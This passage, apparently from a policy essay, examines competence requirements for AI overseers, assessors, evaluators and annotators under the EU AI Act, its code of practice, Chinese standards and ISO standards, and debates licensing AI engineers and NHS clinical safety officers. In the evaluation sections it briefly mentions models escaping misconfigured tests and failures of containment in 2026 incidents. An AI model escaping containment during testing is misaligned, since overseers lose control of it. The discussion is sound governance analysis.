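Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, regardless of how risky their systems are. It originally required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

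The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, weakened this duty. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and Article 4 now states that they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this means documenting training and awareness programmes, but not certifying each person's competence.

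Suppose a delivery company shows its dispatchers a one-hour film about their new route-planning system. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the dispatchers then knew enough to recognise a bad route. The new wording still requires the company to take their knowledge and work into account, so she can ask whether the film suited both, but she can't object merely because half of the dispatchers learned nothing from it.

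This formally relaxes the duty, but by less than it first appears. The old duty applied only "to their best extent" and did not specify what level was sufficient or how to test for it.

In the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, the European Union gives two reasons for the change. Companies and others had reported that a strict duty would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to compliance costs, especially for smaller firms. The EU does not cite a shortage of trainers or AI-literate staff as a reason. More trainers might have made the duty cheaper to meet, but a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails could still have reasonably objected that the duty did not suit it.

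KI-Campus, a German platform for AI courses, welcomes the change as pragmatic in its notice *EU AI Act* (2026) and stresses that the duty survives. As a course provider, it would benefit from that. The new duty is weak because it concerns what the employer does rather than what the staff can do afterwards. American nuclear plants, in contrast, have to judge their training by its results.

The amendment probably matters little for safety inside frontier AI companies, whose engineers' knowledge of AI goes far beyond literacy. It matters more for the nurse or caseworker who has to notice when a system is wrong. If the system is high-risk, a stronger duty will cover the person who oversees it.

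### Competent people with the authority to intervene

High-risk systems include AI for certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, along with AI safety components of some regulated products. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

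The provider only has to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Including authority is valuable because an overseer who needs a director's permission to overrule a hiring system could be as powerless as NASA's engineers were.

But the deployer decides what competence is necessary. The article sets no qualification, test or minimum number of overseers, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. If an employer doubles the number of applications one overseer must review, an inspector could argue that the overseer lacks the necessary support, but would have no numerical limit to cite.

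Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer may act on it. The system's logs must identify these people, so an inspector can check that at least two took part, but not how carefully they reviewed the match.

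The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover a large share of cases. The article doesn't mention staff shortages, but it also doesn't define "disproportionate", so a government with too few trained staff might well invoke the exception.

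### Why the high-risk duties start later

Most of the high-risk duties, including those on human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin notes that the competence duty in Article 26 remains in the Act, but no deployer has to comply with it yet.

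Some deployers may remain exempt for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to systems that reach the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model if its design is unchanged. A private employer could therefore buy a copy of a 2027 hiring system in 2029 without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

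The official reasons for the delay are late technical standards, late guidance and the late establishment of national authorities. The recitals do not list a shortage of qualified people among them. By contrast, the European Commission justified the delay for medical devices partly by the limited capacity of notified bodies.

A shortage of experts may still have contributed to the delays. Writing the standards and staffing the authorities both presumably require experts in both AI and product safety, so having too few would delay both. This is a guess, and slow committees or governments that appointed their authorities late would explain the delays equally well. Even with plenty of qualified people, the EU would probably have postponed the duties if the standards had still been missing.

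The missing standards would also have increased the demand for assessors. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess the system itself if it has applied the official standards. If neither those standards nor replacement specifications from the Commission exist, the provider must have an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards, but they can do so only if they also follow standards or specifications for the AI requirements. If the duties had started on time, notified bodies would have faced extra work just as they were trying to qualify for it. This is a good practical reason for linking the two dates, although the recitals do not give it.

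### Outside assessors

The Act sets stricter competence requirements for notified bodies than for overseers. Article 31 requires them to have "the requisite competence in the specific field" and permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI. A notified body may use subcontractors, but it must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work.

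Another rule protects assessors' independence but makes them harder to recruit. Assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, so an experienced engineer can become one only if she stops building such systems.

A national notifying authority checks the body before it can start work. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the body presented an accreditation certificate, or two months if it presented other documentary evidence. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

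The Omnibus adds codes that limit each assessor's designation to particular kinds of AI. Some codes refer to the product that contains the AI, some to biometric uses and some to the underlying technology. An assessor competent in medical imaging would therefore not automatically be allowed to assess AI in a lift.

The Omnibus is also meant to bring more assessors into the system. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application if the product law allows it. The European Union says this should speed up designation "while maintaining the same level of scrutiny". Bodies already designated under certain product laws can assess AI in products covered by those laws before they are designated under the AI Act, but only if their independence, competence and staffing have been checked against the Act's requirements. They must apply for designation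 under the Act by 28 January 2028.

Like the 13-week extension for English building inspectors, this lets existing professionals continue working while they complete a new procedure. It lasts much longer, though, and a body with a good record in checking pressure vessels may have little experience of software that learned its behaviour from data. The prior check of competence is therefore the most important safeguard.

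Except in biometrics, providers of systems that are high-risk because of their use check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, so most providers will never deal with an outside assessor. The Act requires the provider to have a quality management system that covers "resource management" and the responsibilities of managers and staff, but the list of required contents has no specific item on the competence of the people who check compliance.

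The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of these systems. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider under Article 43 how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have "adequate capacities and resources". This provision predates the Omnibus. It is the clearest case in the Act where a shortage can legally prevent a stricter requirement, because having too few assessors gives the Commission a reason to let providers go on checking themselves.

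A shortage of assessors does not, however, justify skipping an assessment that the Act already requires. Under Article 46, a national authority may temporarily allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the technical requirements. The Act is as strict here as the rule on shipping dispensations.

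### National authorities and the AI Office

Article 70 requires each national authority to have enough staff permanently available. Together, these staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and laws. Few individuals would have all of this expertise, so it works better as a requirement for a team.

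Member states must review these competence and resource needs every year. Every two years they must report their authorities' staffing and finances to the Commission and say whether these are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025, and the next are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties start. Governments may be reluctant to admit that their own authorities are too weak. Authorities can call on experts from a scientific panel that advises the Commission, but may have to pay for their advice.

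The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Omnibus will also make it the exclusive supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission will also have to assess systems the office supervises if the law requires outside assessment before sale.

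Under a recital, the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff "with in-depth competences and technical expertise", without affecting the EU's budget procedure. A recital can guide how people interpret a law, but it does not by itself create a duty to hire.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice considered the EU AI Office too small. In a statement included in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online copy of those rules, they wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 implementing the AI Act overall. They described the market for top technical talent willing to work in government as "extremely tight" and recommended higher pay, faster recruitment and head-hunting trips to California.

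Their remedies suggest that they saw the problem as at least partly about pay and procedure. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had used these methods to hire from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is evidence that a government can compete for such people, but each hire left a gap at the company they came from, and European hiring could take staff from Britain.

### Who may evaluate the most capable models

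The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but signatories commit to assessing risks such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams that "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". It lists three indicative qualifications:

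- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge

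The list is flexible because the qualifications are alternatives and only indicative. But all three are proxies for competence. A team with a virologist who has a PhD and an engineer with three years' experience could still miss a dangerous capability because neither knows how to elicit it from the model.

Another part of the code comes closer to a performance test. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out what a model can do, and must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse it. If criminals could make a model write working malware by giving it better tools and more attempts, a team that tried only a few simple prompts would fall short, regardless of its members' degrees. The standard rises as attackers improve, but it is hard to check because nobody knows exactly how skilled they are.

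The listed qualifications also focus on whether a team can measure a risk. They do not mention the ability to keep a model contained during the test, although containment failed in the incidents of 2026. Someone who knows about cyberattacks or loss of control might have that skill, but a specialist in biological weapons could easily lack it.

Teams also need adequate access to the model, information, computing power, staff and engineering support. The code suggests that at least 20 business days for an evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is useful because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise lead to shorter tests. But the code sets no minimum team size, and a developer that hires outside evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff. Britain's rail regulator would expect the developer to check this itself.

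### When a developer finds no outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by independent outsiders in addition to the developer's own. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential commercial information if they need access to it.

There are two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe under the code. It is also excused if it fails to appoint qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it has identified.

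A developer that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty from the lack of an outside evaluation when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In principle, this should stop the release of a model that the developer's own tests show to be only just safe enough. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and the code doesn't specify how much weight to give the uncertainty.

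The exception prevents a few busy evaluators from holding up every new model. It may also discourage developers from hiring an unqualified firm just to satisfy the rule. Without the exception, an evaluator that knew a developer had no alternative could demand almost any price.

However, a failed search doesn't prove a shortage, because the code doesn't specify what pay or conditions the developer must offer. The search could fail because the developer pays too little, allows too little time or insists on a contract that serious researchers would refuse to sign. A researcher who rejected the developer's confidentiality terms might not even count as qualified.

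The suggested search is also short. It gives 20 business days to the call and 20 to the tests, which makes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract and set up access. Good evaluators may have committed to other work months earlier. The word "early" helps, because a developer that opened its call a month before release would have trouble claiming it had started early.

The exception has weaker controls than a shipping dispensation. It applies to one model at a time, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission and can use it again for the next model. Developers must report their safety measures and processes to the AI Office, so officials should be able to learn which developers use the exception and how often. If the same company needed it for every release, the likely cause would be its planning or the terms it offered, especially if its competitors had found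 evaluators.

The number of models under the code will affect how often developers need the exception for when no evaluator is available. The chairs drafted the rules assuming they would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold, which presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the scope, many more developers could compete for the same evaluators. Some would avoid this through the separate exception for similarly safe models, but the rest could more credibly claim that no evaluator was available.

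When developers cannot find a qualified evaluator, the EU lets them release with less evidence instead of requiring them to wait until one is free. The original rule included this exception specifically for such shortages.

### Examined annotators in China

China has more specific rules for annotators, a much less specialised group who label or rate the examples a model learns from, such as by marking an answer as harmful. Two national standards from 2025, GB/T 45654 on generative AI services and GB/T 45674 on data annotation, include requirements for training and examining annotators and for separating their roles. Both standards are formally recommended, not compulsory.

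An earlier technical document, TC260-003 (2024), describes how such a system works. The company trains its annotators in the rules of the task, the tools, quality checks and data security, then examines them and authorises those who pass. It retrains and re-examines them regularly, and can suspend or withdraw their authorisation. No one may both label and review in the same task, and the company must allow enough time for each task.

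This is close to the rail industry's cycle of assessment, authorisation and withdrawal. Separating the roles ensures that a second person sees the work, and the rule on time addresses the danger that a company will hurry qualified people to meet its targets. But the company writes and marks the examination itself, so if it can't find enough good annotators, it can make the questions easier and every annotator will still have passed.

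Examinations also suit annotation better than model evaluation, because an examiner can prepare a hundred answers, decide in advance which are harmful, and count the candidate's mistakes. The test measures how closely the candidate's judgments match the company's or the government's definition of harmful content, which may include political content. A high score shows that the annotator can apply the rules, but not that the rules make the model safe.

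### What technical standards add

Technical standards mostly describe a process for managing competence, though they could supply the detail that the laws leave out. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, sets no minimum qualification. It requires an organisation to work out what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance. The organisation must ensure that they are competent on the basis of education, training or experience, take action if they are not, check whether the action worked, and keep evidence.

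Two companies can therefore both follow the standard even if one requires its testers to have a PhD and the other requires a two-week course. An outside auditor can ask how each company decided and whether its records support the decision. This helps only if the auditor knows enough to recognise a poor answer. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit these management systems.

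The draft European standard prEN 18286 could have more legal effect, because it covers the quality management systems that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. Since the Act mentions only "resource management", the standard's wording on staff could in practice become the competence rule for these providers.

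Functional safety standards do not settle how much staff must know about AI either. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to use AI in safety functions, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI safety in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. ISO 26262 requires people to have enough skill, competence and qualifications for their responsibilities, but leaves the carmaker to decide how much its engineers must know about neural networks. IEC 61508 gives more guidance by listing the factors to consider when judging competence.

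British defence policy is similar. JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, implements several ethical principles, including that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. It also provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, named senior people who must answer for how a defence organisation uses AI. Naming an officer makes it clearer who is to blame for a poor decision about competence, but does not establish how much understanding a drone operator needs.

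### Leaving the decision to the organisation

| Rule | Whose competence | Requirement | Who first decides whether it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI | Measures that support AI literacy; no set level | Their employer |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence, training, authority and support | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies | "Requisite" competence; enough permanent staff | A national notifying authority |
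| AI Act, Article 70 | National authorities | Enough staff with in-depth understanding | The member state, which reports to the Commission |
| EU code, Appendix 3.4 | Model evaluation teams | Technical and domain expertise; indicative qualifications | The developer |
| Chinese annotation rules | Data annotators | Training, an examination and separate roles | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | People whose work affects AI performance | Competence from education, training or experience | The organisation, then an auditor if it seeks certification |

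Only notified bodies need outside approval of their competence before they start work. In most other cases, the organisation that needs the staff also decides who is competent.

There are good reasons not to prescribe specific qualifications in law. The same law has to cover a small employer's hiring software and a border agency's face recognition, and no single qualification would suit both. Fixed credentials also go out of date. A law that required a particular course in 2023 might now require knowledge of models that nobody uses, and exclude people who learned on the job. Developers also usually know their own systems better than regulators do, at least until regulators can recruit equally skilled staff.

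A company short of qualified people has a reason to conclude that less competence is necessary, and a flexibly worded competence requirement lets it do so without asking for an exemption or breaking a clear rule. Such requirements are therefore particularly easy to relax in practice. A manager with a vacancy and a deadline may sincerely come to believe that the available candidate is good enough.

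Written reasons would help because a company would have to explain why it needed a specialist last year but not this year. The AI Act partly provides for this by requiring public bodies, private companies that provide public services and certain other deployers to describe how they will implement human oversight before they first use many high-risk systems. They must normally also notify the authority of their assessment. Article 26, which covers deployers in general, requires neither step.

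The law could also require organisations to test their staff's performance without specifying a degree or years of experience. A deployer could plant errors among real cases, much as the developer planted leaks to test its approver, and record how many its overseers find. An inspector could then compare this year's results with last year's, as long as the deployer had not made the test easier. This would be easy for hiring software, where the deployer could plant wrongly rejected applications. It would be much harder for model evaluation, where the examiners would first need models with known dangerous capabilities.

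## Licences and certificates for AI engineers

Under a licensing system, an outside body, not the employer, decides who is competent. The EU's AI Act does not require engineers to hold a licence before they build or test a model. American software engineers have argued about licences since the 1990s, and from 2013 to 2019 they could take a licensing examination in software engineering.

### The dispute over software

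In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. Its licensing board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define the standard for an examination. ACM's governing Council opposed licensing, calling it "premature" in May 1999, according to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM. In June 2000 the Council withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too closely associated with promoting licences. It worried that the public would treat a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and believed that nobody yet knew enough to guarantee that.

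ACM also asked a task force, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, to consider software on which lives depend. The chairs explain its conclusions in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. The task force unanimously rejected licensing the engineers who develop such software as Professional Engineers, the existing licence for fields such as civil engineering. Under the model law, that licence required an accredited degree, an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, four years' experience and a second examination.

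Several of the task force's reasons applied only to this licensing system. Software engineers would have had to study thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, and most states granted licences for life. After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners had switched entirely to multiple-choice questions, which the task force thought could not test skill with safety-critical software. Nearly all states exempted company employees, so almost everyone who wrote such software could have kept working without a licence.

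A legislature could fix those problems, but the shortage of software engineers was harder to get around. The task force argued that nobody would accept a licence that excluded many people while employers could not find enough engineers. The examination would therefore test only for "minimal competence", which would do little for safety-critical software. In that case a shortage weakens the licence before anyone sits the examination, even without later exemptions.

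Supporters thought a minimum was still worth having. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that developed the software examination, gives an example in his 2011 slides, *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*. A young entrepreneur with no formal education, working in a basement, writes the code for a hot-pizza vending machine. A vending company buys the design, and a fault in the original code makes a machine explode, burning two people. A licensing law might not stop anyone from writing such code, but it could require a qualified engineer to approve it before the company sold the machine.

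In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden (2026) makes a similar argument about accountability and extends it to AI. Structural engineers are personally responsible for the plans they stamp, while software engineers can release code that kills people without comparable consequences. California began licensing civil engineers only after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing around 400 people. This history doesn't show how much safer the licences made the state's dams.

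Supporters did not necessarily want to license everyone. Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that* reports that the software author Steve McConnell thought only 5 to 10 per cent of software engineers need a licence, mainly those who work on safety-critical systems. In 1996 about 44 per cent of American civil engineering graduates had a licence, but only 9 per cent of electrical engineering graduates did. Many of the others worked under a licensed engineer.

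### An examination with 81 candidates

The software examination began in 2013 with the support of ten state licensing boards. Only 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the national council that ran it. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante had expected at least ten states to require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably every state within a few years after that.

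The council reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017 the software examination had 15, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In February 2018 the council decided to end the software examination after the April 2019 sitting.

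The licensing exam for software engineers ended because too few people took it. Tim Miller, director of examinations at the council that ran it, told the National Society of Professional Engineers that few people with software degrees were taking the fundamentals test that came first. He also said it was hard to attract candidates if state boards did not regulate the profession. IEEE-USA InSight also names the fundamentals test as an obstacle, since many competent software engineers had not studied what it covered.

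The episode is poor evidence about whether licences make software safer, because so few people got one. It does show that engineers will mostly ignore a demanding credential if they can keep their jobs without it. A compulsory licence would have had plenty of candidates, but its administrators would also have had to answer the task force's question of how many to fail.

### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

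Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a compulsory licence for people who build commercial AI products. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic. She cites Michael Roberts and colleagues, who examined 62 models for diagnosing or predicting the disease and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using some tools of this kind on patients.

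Under Sharma's proposal, a federal board would decide who counts as an AI engineer. She thinks the definition must include people who train models, but leaves the board to decide whether it also covers people who compile the data and test the model. She would exempt academic research and open-source work, much as a doctor who only does laboratory research does not need a licence to practise. The board could later create several tiers of licence, or let unlicensed people do some of the work.

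To get a licence, candidates would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate their competence. AI degrees would include compulsory teaching on safety, security and ethics. Sharma says very few did. Licensed engineers would have to follow the profession's technical and ethical standards, and would owe a duty of care to people outside the company whom their work might harm. A tribunal could investigate complaints and then fine an engineer, order more training, restrict her licence or take it away.

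Suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a model without a test that the standards require. Without a licensing law, he can give the job to someone else if she objects. Under Sharma's scheme, she could reply that obeying would be malpractice and could end her career, and any replacement would need a licence and face the same risk. The company would probably also pay for its engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so it would have a financial reason not to give such an order.

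The same protection could limit workloads. Sharma points out that a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if this would compromise care. A licensed reviewer of AI training tasks could also refuse to rush her reviews, provided the standards specified how much review was enough. This would address a gap in most of the competence rules in AI law, which leave employers free to relax standards in practice by increasing workloads.

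But a licensed engineer could refuse only what the standards clearly forbid. The testers who felt that OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT update was slightly off, for example, could not have named a professional standard that it broke. Courts would judge engineers by customary care, which is what competent members of the profession do, and Sharma wants courts to tolerate minority opinions that have responsible support. An employer could then look for a licensed engineer with a convenient minority opinion.

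### Objections to licensing AI engineers

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, favours treating software developers as professionals but doubts that this suits AI engineers, because their field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma thinks the lack of standards is a reason to create the profession, since licensing would force engineers to agree on some. She notes that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A standard can forbid the worst practices even if nobody knows what ideal practice is.

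Her reply is convincing for basic errors, such as testing a medical model on data from the same patients it was trained on. It is less convincing for the most capable models, where experts may disagree about whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability. Sharma cites psychiatry's diagnostic manual as an example of careful standards, but thousands of experts spent six years preparing the edition she describes. AI changes so quickly that standards that took as long would be out of date by the time they were published. A licence would therefore probably certify sound general practice and leave the newest risks to individual judgement.

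Another objection to licensing is that hundreds of people may contribute to one model. The ACM task force asked whether a licensing law would cover testers, project managers or even software librarians. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all its structural elements. Sharma would likewise make the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the attempts to break it.

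This would greatly reduce the number of licences needed. At a company with 400 engineers, McConnell's share of 5 to 10 per cent would be 20 to 40 people. But an approver who is responsible for everything still has to rely on work she can't check herself. She can recalculate the load on a steel rod, but she can't calculate how a model will behave in every conversation. She could insist on better evidence before signing, which is a large part of the reason to have an approver. Competent people might also turn the job down if they could lose their livelihood over a colleague's hidden mistake, which would make approvers even scarcer.

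Sharma's federal licence would stop companies from choosing the most lenient American state, but they could still move abroad to avoid it. A law could still cover them by requiring a licensed approver for any AI product sold in the United States, wherever its engineers worked. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign providers that sell in Europe. Work that never reaches a customer is harder to cover. Under Sharma's exemption for research, an internal experiment might not need a licensed engineer, although models have got out of misconfigured tests before release.

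Finally, a licence could shrink the supply of engineers, as economists argue strict rules did with electricians. Sharma replies that critics generalise from the worst cases, such as licences for braiding hair. Even harsh critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality, and customers can't judge the quality of AI. To stop engineers from using the licence to keep out competitors, she would put lay members on the licensing board, apply competition law to the board, and possibly let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

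These safeguards address deliberate exclusion, but an honest and difficult examination would also reduce supply at first. If the board made the examination easier to avoid this, the licence would be weaker evidence of competence. Licensing boards also need staff. Sharma quotes a description of America's state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", and says that they underenforce their standards as a result. She asks for generous funding for the AI board. Without it, AI engineers could face strict requirements, but nobody would check whether they followed them once licensed.

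### The clinical safety officer in English healthcare

England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires someone similar to Sharma's licensed approver, including for AI. Two standards govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered and suitably experienced clinician with training in managing clinical risk.

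Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The manufacturer's officer would consider, for example, how often the tool leaves out a drug or adds one that nobody mentioned. The hospital's officer would ask who checks the draft, how much time they have, and what happens if a wrong dose reaches the patient's record. Each officer oversees a safety case, the evidence that their organisation has found the risks and reduced them. The hospital needs its own safety case because a tool that is safe in one clinic may not be safe in another. An officer also has to reassess the risks when the tool changes.

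Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the officer's training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that officers complete alone. In their experience, good officers understand the technology, have enough clinical experience to foresee how staff will use it, and are confident enough to challenge senior managers. A short course can introduce risk assessment, but it can't give an inexperienced nurse that confidence or teach a surgeon how language models fail.

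Organisations often do not follow the standards at all. In 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 of them reported 14,747 uses of digital products. Among the uses with complete enough answers, only 17 per cent had both safety cases and 70 per cent had neither. They counted 5,982 uses with neither, and reached their widely reported figure of more than 10,000 by applying the 70 per cent share to the remaining uses.

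Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust gave similar figures in July 2026. It had about 135 systems that needed the documents, and 11 had both safety cases. The trust warned that organisations disagree about which systems the standards cover, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. In the national survey, some hospital trusts reported three products and others more than a thousand.

A product without a safety case may still be safe. Some of the software is older than the standards, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues object that serious faults can stay hidden for years, citing a coding error that put wrong heart-risk scores on patients' records from 2009 to 2016. They didn't assess the quality of the existing safety cases, and they warn that some organisations just fill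 in a template. So nobody can tell from these data how much harm the officers prevent.

### Too few officers, or too little time?

In the same survey, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026, organisations had on average the equivalent of about one full-time officer, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at the boards that plan local services. The officers probably have less time than these figures suggest, because they usually do the work on top of another job. At 11 organisations, the officer was a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director.

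The average trust in the first analysis used 107 products, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. If each safety case took two weeks, an officer who worked 44 weeks a year could complete 22 a year and would need almost four years to cover all 80. The two-week figure is an assumption, and many trusts have far fewer products than average. But updates and new AI tools would add to the work in the meantime.

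This looks more like a shortage of posts than of qualified people. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* refers to thousands of trained clinical safety officers, and a clinician can qualify in a couple of days. The hospitals lack clinicians' time, which they can provide only by taking clinicians away from patients or hiring more. The researchers also found that staff misunderstood the standards and that organisations had weak systems for applying them, so extra officers alone would not solve the problem.

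The rule is also easy to ignore. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* states that buyers routinely check whether manufacturers comply, but about three quarters of the uses with adequate data had no evidence of compliance. Nobody monitors compliance centrally. NHS England notes that health bodies still only have to take the existing standards into account ("have regard to" them). Parliament has since provided for a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and for extending it to IT suppliers, from February 2026. Future versions of the standards are likely to use these powers.

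Some clinicians don't know that the standards exist when they adopt AI. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, say a letter from NHS England about AI note-taking tools revealed that many were unaware of their legal obligations. Both helped write the compliance study and do commercial work in the field, so they could benefit from stricter enforcement. 8fold Governance, a consultancy in the same field, accepts some of the findings in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* but wants more attention paid to capacity and proportionality than to headline numbers.

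### What the review might change

NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, partly because of AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. All the focus groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and participants widely supported stricter rules for riskier products. They also called for better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring the standards. NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI.

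The compliance researchers would also create tiers of officer. A newly trained officer might assess an appointment system, while an AI tool that suggests diagnoses would require an officer with much more experience. This would match competence to the task better than one short course for everybody. It would also make qualified officers scarcer for the products hospitals most want to adopt, so the tiers would need to come with paid time and supervised practice.

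The registration rule is also open to question. Safehand, a consultancy that works with the standards, names it as one of the first things to reconsider in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025). Registration means that an officer who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, much as Sharma intends for engineers. But it also excludes a software safety engineer with twenty years' experience who is not a clinician. For an AI product, it might be safer to require both a clinician and a software safety engineer than to choose which of them should sign.

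England's experience suggests that appointing a qualified approver works only if she has enough time for each product and the organisation can't go ahead without her approval.

### Private certificates

Anyone who wants proof of AI skills without a licence can buy a certificate. The best-known certificates come from professional associations and cloud computing companies. The terms below are from 2025, and issuers revise them often.

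| Certificate | Main subject | Examination | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Professional (IAPP, a privacy association) | Laws, risks and company policies for AI | 100 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours 45 minutes | None |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers) | Managing the security of AI systems | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours 30 minutes | One of two established security credentials |
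| Certified AI Practitioner (Amazon Web Services) | Basic AI concepts and Amazon's AI services | 65 questions, 90 minutes | None |
| Professional Machine Learning Engineer (Google Cloud) | Building and running models on Google's cloud | 50 to 60 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours | None; three years' experience recommended |

These examinations can show that someone knows the vocabulary, the main laws or a company's products. None of them requires a candidate to search a live test environment for a leak, elicit capabilities that a model doesn't readily show, or tell a waiting team that its release has to stop. ISACA's prerequisite adds some evidence of experience, though mostly in conventional security. Certificates for auditors have similar limits.

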